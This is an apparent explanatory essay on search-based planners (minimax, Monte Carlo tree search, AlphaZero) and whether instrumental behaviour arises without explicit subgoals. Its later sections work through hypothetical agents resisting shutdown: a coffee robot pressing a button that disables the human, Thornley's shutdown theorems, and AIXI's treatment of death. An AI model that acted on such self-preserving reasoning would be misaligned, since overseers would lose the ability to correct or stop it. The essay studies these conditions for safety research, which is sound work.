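# Whether search-based planners without explicit subgoals still show instrumental behaviour

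## How a search-based planner chooses its actions

A search-based planner is a program that picks its actions by simulating possible futures and comparing how well they score. Chess and Go programs are the best-known examples, and people also use similar planners in logistics and chemical synthesis. The scores come from a final objective, the one quantity the designers built the planner to maximise, such as winning the game or total reward.

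Search-based planners often appear to pursue things other than their final objective. A chess program guards its queen, shelters its king and takes pawns when it safely can, although the rules of chess award no points for any of this. Behaviour is called instrumental when it occurs because it raises the chance of reaching the final objective. Some instrumental behaviour occurs because programmers wrote a value for each piece into the program. The question here is whether it also appears in a planner that contains no such rule, and in particular whether such a planner would gather resources and resist shutdown, the two kinds that most worry people who study the risks of AI. The answer depends on how a planner gets from the position it receives to the move it makes.

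### The parts of a planner

Any search-based planner has four parts. The world model predicts what follows from an action. In chess the rules determine this exactly, while a robot must use an approximation, often a learned one. The second part is the list of available actions, which in chess are the legal moves. The final objective scores outcomes. The search combines actions into sequences, predicts their outcomes with the world model, and uses the scores of those outcomes to choose the current action.

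Each part of the planner limits the behaviour it can produce. A chess engine's world model includes the board and pieces but not electricity or people, and the engine can only choose chess moves. Searching deeper can't lead it to a plan to stop the operator from closing the program, because the search only considers futures that the model can represent.

### Minimax on a small tree

Minimax is the oldest search method for two-player games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, works through a tree small enough to check by hand. The planner has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the nine resulting positions each have a score from the planner's point of view.

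| Planner's move | Scores after the three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the planner. So it takes the lowest score in each row, then picks the move with the highest of those, which is the middle move with a value of 2. The two 6s are in the rows for the other moves, but the planner rejects those moves because a competent opponent would never allow a 6. The procedure only takes minimums and a maximum over nine numbers, so nothing in it represents caution, although an onlooker might call the play cautious.

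Real games are far too big for this. With *w* moves per position and a depth of *d* moves, the tree has *w*<sup>*d*</sup> end points, and chess offers about 35 moves in a typical middle-game position. A refinement, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches that cannot change the answer. At its best it examines roughly the square root of the total, a thousand end points where plain minimax examines a million. That still leaves the end of the game out of reach from most positions, so the program stops at some horizon, the number of steps ahead that it looks, and scores the unfinished position with an evaluation function. The traditional kind is a weighted sum:

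$$h(s) = c_1 f_1(s) + c_2 f_2(s) + \dots + c_n f_n(s)$$

Here *s* is the position, each *f* measures one feature of it, and each *c* is the weight on that feature. Plaat lists the usual chess features as material (the pieces on the board), mobility (the number of legal moves), king safety and control of the centre.

The chosen move depends heavily on what goes into that sum. The code for the small tree gives every position a second number, which represents material. If the search scores the nine end positions by material instead, the lowest figures become 3 for left, 2 for middle and 1 for right, and the same search now plays left. These numbers are invented, but real programs that score material at their horizon will also sometimes choose a move that gains material when another move leads to a better outcome.

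### Monte Carlo tree search

Go defeated this approach for decades. It has around 200 moves per position, and nobody found an evaluation function that was both fast and good. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, needs no evaluation function at all. It grows a tree by repeated simulation and spends more simulations on moves that have done well. Each round has four phases:

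1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each level by a formula, until it reaches a position with untried moves.
2. Expansion: it adds one new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays the game out from there to the end, in the original version with random moves for both sides.
4. Backup: it carries the result back up the path, adding a visit to every position along the way and also a win if the game ended in one.

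The usual selection formula is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. For each candidate move *j* the program computes

$$\mathrm{score}(j) = \frac{w_j}{v_j} + C\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{v_j}}$$

and follows the move with the highest result. In the first term, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the number of wins the program has seen after move *j* and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the number of times it has tried that move, so the fraction is a win rate. In the second, *N* is the number of visits to the parent position, and the square root is large for moves with few tries. The constant *C* sets how much weight exploration gets. "Bandit" refers to slot machines: a gambler facing several of them has the same problem of when to stop playing the one that has paid best so far.

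Suppose the program has tried move *a* once and won, and move *b* once and lost, with *C* set to 1. Move *a* scores 1 + √(ln 2) = 1.83 and *b* scores 0.83, so the program follows *a*. If *a* wins again, its score drops to 1 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.74 while *b* rises to 1.05. (The example is Plaat's, whose text misprints 1.74 as 1.63.) Even if *a* keeps winning, the program tries *b* again once the parent has ten visits, because *a* then scores 1.51 and *b* scores 1.52. When there is an opponent, the search maximises and minimises at alternate levels, as *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes.

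When time runs out, usually after some thousands of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the method is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the right values given enough simulations. In the pure version, the program scores only wins and losses, with no term for material or territory, which is the most important point for the present question. Practical Go programs soon replaced random playouts with small libraries of good local replies, so a strong Monte Carlo program from those years contains some human advice.

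### Rewards, discounting and value

Games are a special case of decision problems, for which the general model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probability *P<sub>a</sub>*(*s*, *s′*) of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, the reward *R<sub>a</sub>*(*s*, *s′*) for that move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

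Discounting multiplies the value of a reward *k* steps away by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ is the discount factor. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value if γ is 0.9, but only about 0.1% if γ is 0.5. A planner that discounts heavily therefore gains little from long preparation, whatever its objective.

The optimal value of a state, *V\**(*s*), is the expected discounted reward from that state onward if the planner acts as well as possible. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

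$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,\bigl[R_a(s,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

A state's value is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows. In chess, the discount factor γ is 1, each move leads to exactly one position, and the minimum replaces the maximum on the opponent's turns. The reward is zero until the last move, when it becomes +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, so every earlier position gets all of its value from the positions that can follow it. An extra rook is worth having only because it leads to more wins, so its value is wholly instrumental.

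### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero keeps the tree search but replaces the random playouts with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which guides selection, and a single number estimating the final result (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such hybrids, therefore calls the third phase evaluation rather than simulation. AlphaZero starts from random play and trains only on games against itself, without being given values for pieces such as the queen. After each game, training moves the network's estimate towards the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) and its move probabilities towards the visit counts from the search. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion engine with a hand-made evaluation function,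 AlphaZero lost none, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute where a move leads. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which also learns its world model. MuZero converts an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and predicts how each candidate action would change it. The hidden state need not resemble the board as long as it supports accurate planning. Both programs are model-based agents, meaning they use a world model, given or learned, to look ahead. A model-free agent learns from experience which actions bring reward, without a world model. Only a model-based agent can simulate an action it has never tried and find, before choosing, that it leads to a bad outcome.

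### The chess robot and the convergence thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, opens with a robot whose goal is to play chess. Omohundro predicted that the robot would resist being turned off even though nobody had programmed it to protect itself. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 presentation, explains that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that leads to its being turned off scores very low by its own objective. In the talk, Omohundro also predicted that the robot would break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

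Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced each prediction to a conditional: if the goal is good chess, and more resources help with playing better chess, then the robot should try to get more resources. Stuart Russell makes the same argument about survival with his example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The conclusion depends on the middle clause, that more resources help, which is a claim about the robot's circumstances and may be true or false. Omohundro grants exceptions, such as a robot whose goal is to turn itself off, but calls them "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

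The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The thesis claims both that certain things are useful for many ends and that agents will detect this usefulness and act on it, which Bostrom expects them to do more reliably as their intelligence grows. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow restates it as the claim that rationality converges on similar means for many different ends, which we can test using decision theory.

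Bostrom's version has conditions that popular retellings tend to omit. His argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. Resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that lacks the technology to use them, or that arrives after its competitors have taken everything. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because people can have a reason to do something, as nearly everyone does to file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

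Neither author reports an experiment. Their predictions rest on an argument that some researchers think fails at the outset. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to scheme against its operators. This is clearly right about ordinary chess engines because, as explained earlier, their world model has no operators in it. But it leaves the question open for a planner whose model includes its own power supply and the person standing next to it. Omohundro's robot has to be a planner of that kind, rather than a chess engine in a metal body.

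Suppose such a robot does fend off the hand reaching for the plug. Two different mechanisms could produce this behaviour. The robot might have a represented subgoal, an intermediate aim that it stores and that drives its choices, such as a term in its evaluation function for staying switched on. Or the behaviour might be search-derived, meaning that the robot stores no such aim and recomputes its choice at each decision from its world model and final objective. In that case, the search simulates the future in which the plug comes out, finds no won games there, and picks another action.

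Omohundro's language fits the first mechanism. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes him as saying that maximising expected utility causes "the creation of the instrumental subgoal" of not being unplugged, which suggests that the machine acquires a new component. His argument needs only the second mechanism. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) make this explicit in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* with a mathematical agent that only selects the feasible plan with the best final state. The agent places no value on resources, but they argue that it will tend to gather them anyway, even from regions whose condition doesn't affect its objective, because more resources make more plans feasible. Later theorems about power-seeking support a related conclusion for Markov decision processes.

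Chess shows a milder form of this contrast. One program keeps its queen because its evaluation function assigns the piece 900 points. Another scores only wins and losses, and keeps its queen because simulated games without it mostly end badly. The two usually play alike, but they can choose differently when giving up the queen leads to a win that is beyond the first program's search horizon but within reach of the second's playouts. AlphaZero is harder to classify. No programmer assigned its queen a value, but its network may have learned something very like one from finished games. If so, its search uses that learned value, while a pure Monte Carlo program would have to estimate the queen's value through playouts.

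## What it means for a subgoal to be explicit

AlphaZero is hard to classify partly because "having a subgoal" can mean several things. A toy task shows the range. A corridor has four cells in a row. A robot starts in cell 2, a key lies in cell 1, and a locked door stands between cells 3 and 4. The robot can step left, step right or pick up the key, and it can only get through the door with the key in hand. Its final objective is to be in cell 4. Every program that solves this task sends the robot away from the door at some point to fetch the key. The programs differ in whether anything inside them stands for having the key, and in what that thing does. There are five grades, from the most explicit to the least:

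| Grade | Where the intermediate aim is | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored goal | A symbol that directs the search | "Have the key" is on the program's list of goals |
| 2. Written score | A term that a programmer put in the evaluation function | Having the key earns ten points |
| 3. Learned feature | A pattern inside a trained value network | Some pattern of activity tracks the key and raises the estimate |
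| 4. Plan step | The plan that the search is now considering | "Pick up the key" is the second action in the plan |
| 5. Task fact | Nowhere in the planner | No route to cell 4 works without the key |

### Stored goals

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the late 1950s, is the classic program with stored goals. It compared the present situation with the desired one, picked a difference between them, and looked in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. When it could not yet apply the operator, it set up a new goal of reaching a situation where it could, and worked on that first. Newell and Simon illustrated this method, called means-ends analysis, with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance and a car reduces distance, but the car needs a new battery, so getting a battery becomes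 a new goal.

In the corridor, the difference is that the robot is in cell 2 instead of cell 4. Stepping right reduces this difference until the locked door blocks the robot. The program then adds "have the key" to its list, and until the robot has the key, it evaluates steps only by whether they lead to the key. Hierarchical planners also use intermediate goals, but they take them from recipes a programmer supplied, such as "to pass a locked door, get the key, go to the door, then go through".

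A running program can store a goal that appears nowhere in its code. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines a chess program with a rule for adopting the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. The rule doesn't mention the queen, but those circumstances usually arise early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, so the program regularly adopts the goal of bringing out its queen. Reading a planner's source code is therefore not enough to show that it has no subgoals.

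Watching a system act isn't enough to tell whether it has an explicit subgoal. Cummins compares how a novice and an expert deal with an appliance that won't start. The novice knows that unplugged appliances don't start, and from this works out a subgoal of finding out whether the appliance is plugged in. The expert follows a rule to check the plug whenever an appliance won't start. Both check the plug, but only the novice works out a subgoal from a belief about the world. Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different kinds of mistakes.

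### Scores, written and learned

A planner that searches three steps ahead doesn't reach cell 4 from the start, because the shortest route takes five steps, so all its first moves score zero. Suppose a programmer adds ten points for having the key, and the planner gives more weight to earlier points. The robot now goes left and picks up the key, and from there cell 4 is exactly three steps away. But the same planner would also fetch the key when it was useless, such as in a longer corridor where the door was already open and the far end was still more than three steps away. Points for material in chess engines work the same way.

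It is fair to say that the programmer added the ten points as a forecast rather than an aim, since robots with keys are more likely to reach cell 4. But when no simulated future has reached the final objective, the points settle the choice between two moves, so the forecast has the same effect on the robot as an aim would.

A value network can acquire something similar without a programmer adding it. If training produces a pattern of activity that tracks the key and raises the network's estimate, that pattern affects the search much as the ten points did. But the pattern can be hard to find, depending on how the network stores it. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) describes several ways for a system to store a content. One unit might store only that content, or many units might store it together while storing nothing else. The same units might also store several contents at once, in which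 case no part of the network represents only the key.

Philosophers have often refused to call information stored in this last way explicit. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports a widespread wish to exclude a network's connection weights, because the network apparently can't use what they store in further reasoning. Steiner doesn't tie explicitness to any one form of storage. This view is more useful for classifying planners, since an overlapping pattern can steer a search as effectively as a non-overlapping one.

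### A key that the search never looks for

Without the list of goals, the points and the network, the planner is a blind search that tries every action from every situation it has reached, shortest routes first.

| Steps taken | New situations |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 2, no key |
| 1 | Cell 1, no key; cell 3, no key |
| 2 | Cell 1, key |
| 3 | Cell 2, key |
| 4 | Cell 3, key |
| 5 | Cell 4, key |

The search checks only whether the robot is in cell 4 in each situation. The world model records whether the robot has the key, because the door depends on it, but this doesn't affect any score or what the search explores next. The search treats "cell 1, key" exactly as it treats "cell 3, no key", which is a dead end. At the seventh situation, it stops and returns the plan: left, pick up, right, right, right.

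"Pick up the key" is now in the computer's memory as the second action of the plan because the search succeeded, though nothing steered the search towards it. If the planner throws the plan away after each move and searches again, as game programs generally do, the step lasts no longer than the decision that produced it. But if the planner stores the whole plan and carries it out without looking again, it will try to pick up the key even if somebody has unlocked the door in the meantime. For those five moves, the step works rather like a stored goal.

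Monte Carlo tree search is harder to classify because the win rates it records for moves direct its later simulations. A move that captures a pawn may receive thousands of simulations, but the capture is still a plan step, even if it looks like an aim. The move's win rate comes entirely from simulated games that started in the current position, and it falls if those games stop ending in wins. The program therefore has no preference for pawns that it could carry into a different position.

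The last grade, the task fact, does not depend on any planner. In classical planning, the branch of AI that deals with tasks like the corridor, a landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every successful plan. Having the key is a landmark here. If we delete "pick up the key" from the list of actions and search again, the search reaches only cells 1, 2 and 3, so every successful plan must include picking up the key. Even a robot that moves at random until it reaches cell 4 will have picked up the key first, so passing through a landmark is not evidence of a subgoal.

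A planner can also make a landmark more explicit. LAMA, a planner by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, works out landmarks before it starts searching and scores situations partly by how many it still has to reach. Its score therefore includes, in effect, a written term for having the key, although the program supplied that term itself. But most of what interests people who study instrumental behaviour is not a strict landmark. Keeping the queen in chess, for example, makes winning more likely, but a player can win without it.

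### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett discussed a similar case decades before Omohundro described the chess robot. In a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, he recalled a programmer's criticism of a rival chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing stored in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

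Dennett was comfortable with this because of his earlier view of how people predict behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. With the physical stance, one works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice. With the design stance, one follows the program's instructions. With the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine will choose the most rational move given its goals and information. Dennett is willing to call the machine's goals and subgoals its desires, and treats this as a practical decision. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict without the intentional stance.

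Taking the intentional stance towards a machine involves no commitment about what is inside it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) illustrates this with Dennett's example of two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally gets the same results by a different computation. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' behaviour equally well. Likewise, someone taking the intentional stance can say that the robot in the corridor wants the key, whichever of the five grades applies. That description works for predicting the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show which grade applies.

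Cummins suggests two ways the program could bring its queen out early without a stored goal of doing so. In the first, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move for the others. This order should keep the queen at home, but the program rates moves by how aggressive they are, a standard that suits later stages of the game. Few opening moves by the less valuable pieces are aggressive enough, so it reaches the queen too soon. In the second, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents reply in a way that leaves the queen as the only piece able to protect the knights. Cummins remarks that bringing out the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

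In the blind search, the robot fetches the key because the search found that doing so leads to cell 4, and it would leave the key alone if the door were open. The chess programs, by contrast, bring the queen out early because of a quirk in how they pick moves, even though it is a mistake. So a pattern of behaviour with no stored goal behind it is instrumental only if it depends on whether the behaviour helps.

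### Fodor's demand and Kirsh's measure

In "The Persistence of the Attitudes", a chapter of his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied to Dennett that a belief or desire can cause behaviour only if the system explicitly represents its content. He summed this up as "no intentional causation without explicit representation". This requirement applies to data but not to every rule. A chess program must represent the board explicitly because its computations work on that representation, but it may follow a rule without representing it. Whether it represents the queen rule depends on whether consulting the rule is a step in its operations. Fodor assumes that Dennett's program doesn't consult the rule, so the thought about the queen never occurs in the machine and the case is not a counterexample.

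The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents this split between rules and data as the standard reply, and adds that no computer could represent all its rules explicitly. Some have to be built into the hardware, because otherwise the machine would need a further rule for applying each rule and would never start.

Fodor points out that planets move as Kepler's law describes, but nobody concludes that they represent the law. On his account, a system represents a rule only if the rule's content helps cause its behaviour. By that standard, the robot's trip to cell 1 is no evidence of a subgoal about the key until someone has looked at how the program chose it. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that Fodor had never shown how to get from the usefulness of talk about beliefs and desires to the existence of matching internal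 states. Even so, Dennett thought the bolder hypothesis, that such states exist, was worth trying first, much as geneticists learned a great deal by treating genes as discrete units before they found out where that picture fails.

Applied strictly, though, Fodor's test gives an odd result for written scores. A programmer can put the ten points for the key in a data table that the program reads, or write an instruction that adds ten whenever the robot has the key. Fodor would require explicit representation in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Cummins likewise distinguishes executing a rule from representing it, and compares a program that merely executes its queen rule to a rubber band that stretches when pulled. But the two versions of the robot behave identically in every situation, including those where the key is useless, so for the study of instrumental behaviour both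 have to count as having the subgoal.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed instead to measure explicitness by how much computation a system needs to retrieve a piece of information. The numeral 5 represents the number five explicitly, while "the fifth root of 3125" represents it less explicitly, except to someone who has memorised the powers of five. Chandler reports that Kirsh sets the limit at constant time, so retrieval must not take more work as the problem grows. By this standard, the General Problem Solver has an explicit subgoal once "have the key" is at the top of its list. In the blind planner, the need for the key follows from the world model and the objective together, but only a search can extract it. That search covers seven situations in the corridor and would cover far more in a large building.

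Kirsh's measure ranks stored goals and task facts in the right order and allows for degrees in between. Chandler thinks processing time is irrelevant, because information is explicit once a system has extracted and used it. On that view, a plan step is explicit for as long as the plan exists. A more serious limitation is that Kirsh measures access to information of any kind. The robot's program can immediately read which cell it is in, but being in cell 2 isn't one of its aims.

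Other proposals make it too easy to represent something. Chandler cites Robert Hadley's definition, on which a system implicitly represents whatever follows from a true description of its structure together with accurate science. The blind planner would then represent the need for the key, but Chandler points out that tyre marks on a dead animal might also represent a Michelin 145 SR tyre. Chandler proposes instead that a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, and no internal state has the job of triggering it. This fits a fungus that strangles and eats roundworms, but it fits Chandler's example of the queen poorly, because in Cummins's version nobody designed the program to bring the queen out early.

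### A lookup table as a test case

A definition for planners can borrow from Fodor and Kirsh without adopting either in full. An intermediate condition is an explicit subgoal if some part of the planner represents it and makes the planner favour choices that lead towards it, even when the current search has found no route from that condition to the final objective. Requiring a representation excludes facts about the task, and requiring this influence on choices excludes plan steps, which affect a choice only through the outcomes that the search has simulated.

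A lookup table is a good test of this definition. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The best policy for the corridor fits in a table of six entries. Until the robot has the key, it steps left in cells 2 and 3 and picks up the key in cell 1. Once it has the key, it steps right in all three cells. A program that stores these entries has no world model or objective and simulates nothing. Someone else did the search in advance and kept only the resulting actions. Chess endgame tables for up to seven pieces are similar, but they store the outcome of each position, so the program must still pick a move that preserves it.

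The table and the blind search move the robot identically, so anyone who takes the intentional stance will say that both want the key. Both also want it in Nate Soares's behaviourist sense of "wanting". If the door is then unlocked and the blind search's world model is updated, the search sends the robot right twice and finishes. The table still sends the robot left to fetch a key it doesn't need, as a stored goal or a written score might. An experimenter who checked only whether the behaviour outlasted its usefulness would conclude that the table had a subgoal.

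The table has no explicit subgoal under the definition, because no part of it represents having the key. Each entry only pairs a situation with an action. If we change the entry for cell 2 without the key from "left" to "right", the robot moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, because the entry for cell 3 still sends it back to cell 2. In the General Problem Solver, by contrast, "have the key" is a single item that guides the robot from any of the three cells.

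This conclusion depends on the table being uncompressed. For a building with a thousand rooms the table would be enormous, and anyone trying to shorten it would soon write a rule like "if you don't have the key, go to it". Part of the program would then represent the key. Trained networks are far too small to store a separate entry for every situation in a game like chess, so a network that never searches could still contain an explicit subgoal.

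A search-based planner therefore has no explicit subgoals if its intermediate aims exist only as plan steps or task facts (grades 4 and 5). Stored goals, written scores, or a learned feature that influences its choices in the same way would disqualify it. Minimax that searches every line to the end of the game qualifies, as does Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts. The stronger Go programs that followed don't quite qualify, because their playouts include human advice. The lookup table has no subgoals, but it doesn't search, so it isn't a search-based planner. Whether AlphaZero and MuZero qualify depends on what their networks have learned.

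## How self-preservation follows from a single objective, and when it does not

A planner with no explicit subgoals can still protect itself, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that it sometimes must. He made this argument in a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The thread began with *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The article argues that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't go through natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

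Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent "will necessarily press that button as part of the optimal solution", although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power. He called this a simple mathematical observation, but the result depends on numbers he did not give.

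### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose the coffee is five steps away and each step carries a 2% risk that the human switches the robot off for good. The robot carries a button that eliminates this risk. Pressing it takes one step, during which the human can still switch the robot off. Getting the coffee is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0.

A robot that goes straight for the coffee has to survive five risky steps, so it succeeds with probability 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.904. A robot that presses first has to survive only one, so it succeeds with probability 0.98. Without discounting, the planner presses first because that has the higher probability of success, even though nothing in the planner assigns a value to staying on.

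Discounting makes the lost step matter. The coffee arrives at step five by the direct route and at step six by way of the button, so with a discount factor γ the two plans are worth

$$V_{\text{straight}} = \gamma^5 \times 0.98^5 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{press}} = \gamma^6 \times 0.98$$

Dividing both by γ<sup>5</sup> × 0.98 shows that pressing wins only if γ is greater than 0.98<sup>4</sup>, which is about 0.922.

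| Discount factor | Value of going straight | Value of pressing first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.904 | 0.980 | Press |
| 0.95 | 0.699 | 0.720 | Press |
| 0.9 | 0.534 | 0.521 | Go straight |

The smaller the risk, the more patient the planner must be for pressing the button to be worthwhile. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the discount factor must exceed 0.999<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.996, and this threshold approaches 1 as the risk approaches zero. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore ignores the button whenever the risk is below about 0.25% per step. So Russell's "however small" holds only if delay doesn't reduce the value of the reward or if pressing the button causes no delay. Either assumption is easy to build into a toy problem, and Russell may have had one in mind, but his description includes neither.

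Whether the planner presses the button also depends on how far ahead it searches. The direct route reaches the coffee within five steps, but the route through the button takes six. A planner that searches five steps ahead therefore scores the direct route at 0.904 and the button route at 0, and takes the direct route. A planner that searches six steps ahead finds the coffee on both routes and, without discounting, presses the button.

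This holds only if the depth-five planner sticks to its plan. Most game programs search again after every move. If the robot does the same, then after one step the coffee is four steps away and the route via the button takes five, so both fit within the horizon. Going straight succeeds with probability 0.922 and pressing the button first with 0.98, so the robot presses it after all, and the short horizon has only delayed self-protection by one step.

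### Four conditions

The robot presses because four conditions hold:

1. Its world model covers shutdown, so that some simulated futures end early.
2. At least one available action changes the chance of shutdown.
3. The search looks far enough ahead to reach the payoff that shutdown would prevent, even after the time spent on protection.
4. Continuing is worth more than stopping, by enough to pay for the protective action.

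Removing any of them changes the behaviour. If the world model leaves out the human, the planner predicts that both routes are certain to succeed, so pressing the button only adds a step. With any discounting, the robot skips the button and still faces the 2% risk of shutdown at every step, but the planner doesn't predict it. If the world model includes the human but the robot has no button, the planner correctly predicts a 9.6% chance that the robot will be shut down and fail, and the robot sets off anyway because no available plan does better.

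*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses an inequality to compare two policies, in which keeping the system running has a higher value than accepting interruption. It mentions several reasons why the inequality might fail, such as the task being finished or another system being able to take it over.

Suppose that whenever the human shuts the coffee robot down, a second robot delivers the coffee on the same schedule with probability 0.9. The coffee then arrives with probability 0.990 if the first robot goes straight and 0.998 if it presses first. The replacement reduces the advantage of pressing from 0.076 to less than 0.008, and a discount factor below about 0.992 cancels it. This assumes that the final objective is for the coffee to arrive. If the objective counts only coffee that the first robot delivers, the second robot makes no difference.

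The coffee robot maximises a number, but a similar result holds for agents that only rank outcomes consistently. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices change only the probability of shutdown. Thornley proves that if the agent meets six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and looking at least one step ahead, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed when it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and reliably cause the button to be pressed when it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

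That theorem leaves out what an agent must give up to interfere with the button, so it corresponds to a coffee robot that can interfere without giving anything up. A further theorem includes this sacrifice and shows that more patient agents will give up more to control the button. In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent to a final step with no discoveries, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

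Thornley considers making agents impatient as a remedy. By the arithmetic above, a coffee robot with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the button alone. But it also values coffee fifty steps away at about half a percent of coffee now, so it would be a poor choice for any long job.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

Shutdown scored 0 for the coffee robot and coffee scored 1, so the robot did better by staying on. Suppose instead that the robot loses 1 point per step, a common way to make robots finish faster, and that coffee earns 3. A successful five-step trip now scores −2, while shutting down immediately scores 0. If the robot can reach its own off switch, the same search will choose a plan that uses it. If coffee earns 10, a successful trip scores 5, and the robot again does better by staying on.

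*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for AIXI, an ideal planner that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its behaviour is a useful limiting case.

For technical reasons, the probabilities that AIXI's world model assigns to the next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the chance of death, meaning that the agent receives no further observations and takes no further actions. If ν is the environment model, the chance of death after action *a<sub>t</sub>* is

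$$L = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)$$

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe next. If those probabilities add up to 0.98, the chance of death is 2%.

They first prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying in this sense has the same value as entering a state that gives zero reward forever. This is why the sign of the rewards matters. They consider a version of the agent that knows its true environment and always has at least one action with nonzero value. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

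Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves the best policy in an endless task unchanged, but it can change the best policy when the value of death stays fixed at zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. At each step, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, while always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the risky policy becomes the better one.

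Martin and colleagues point out that the agent "does not need to encode an explicit representation of death" to reason about death effectively. It has no symbol for being dead and no bonus for surviving, so survival is not an explicit subgoal. Death appears in its world model only as missing probability.

Wyeth and Hutter question this interpretation, and know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. But this matters less for ordinary planners, whose designers can include a state that gives zero reward forever. The effect of the reward's sign then follows from that state, regardless of what the missing probability in AIXI means.

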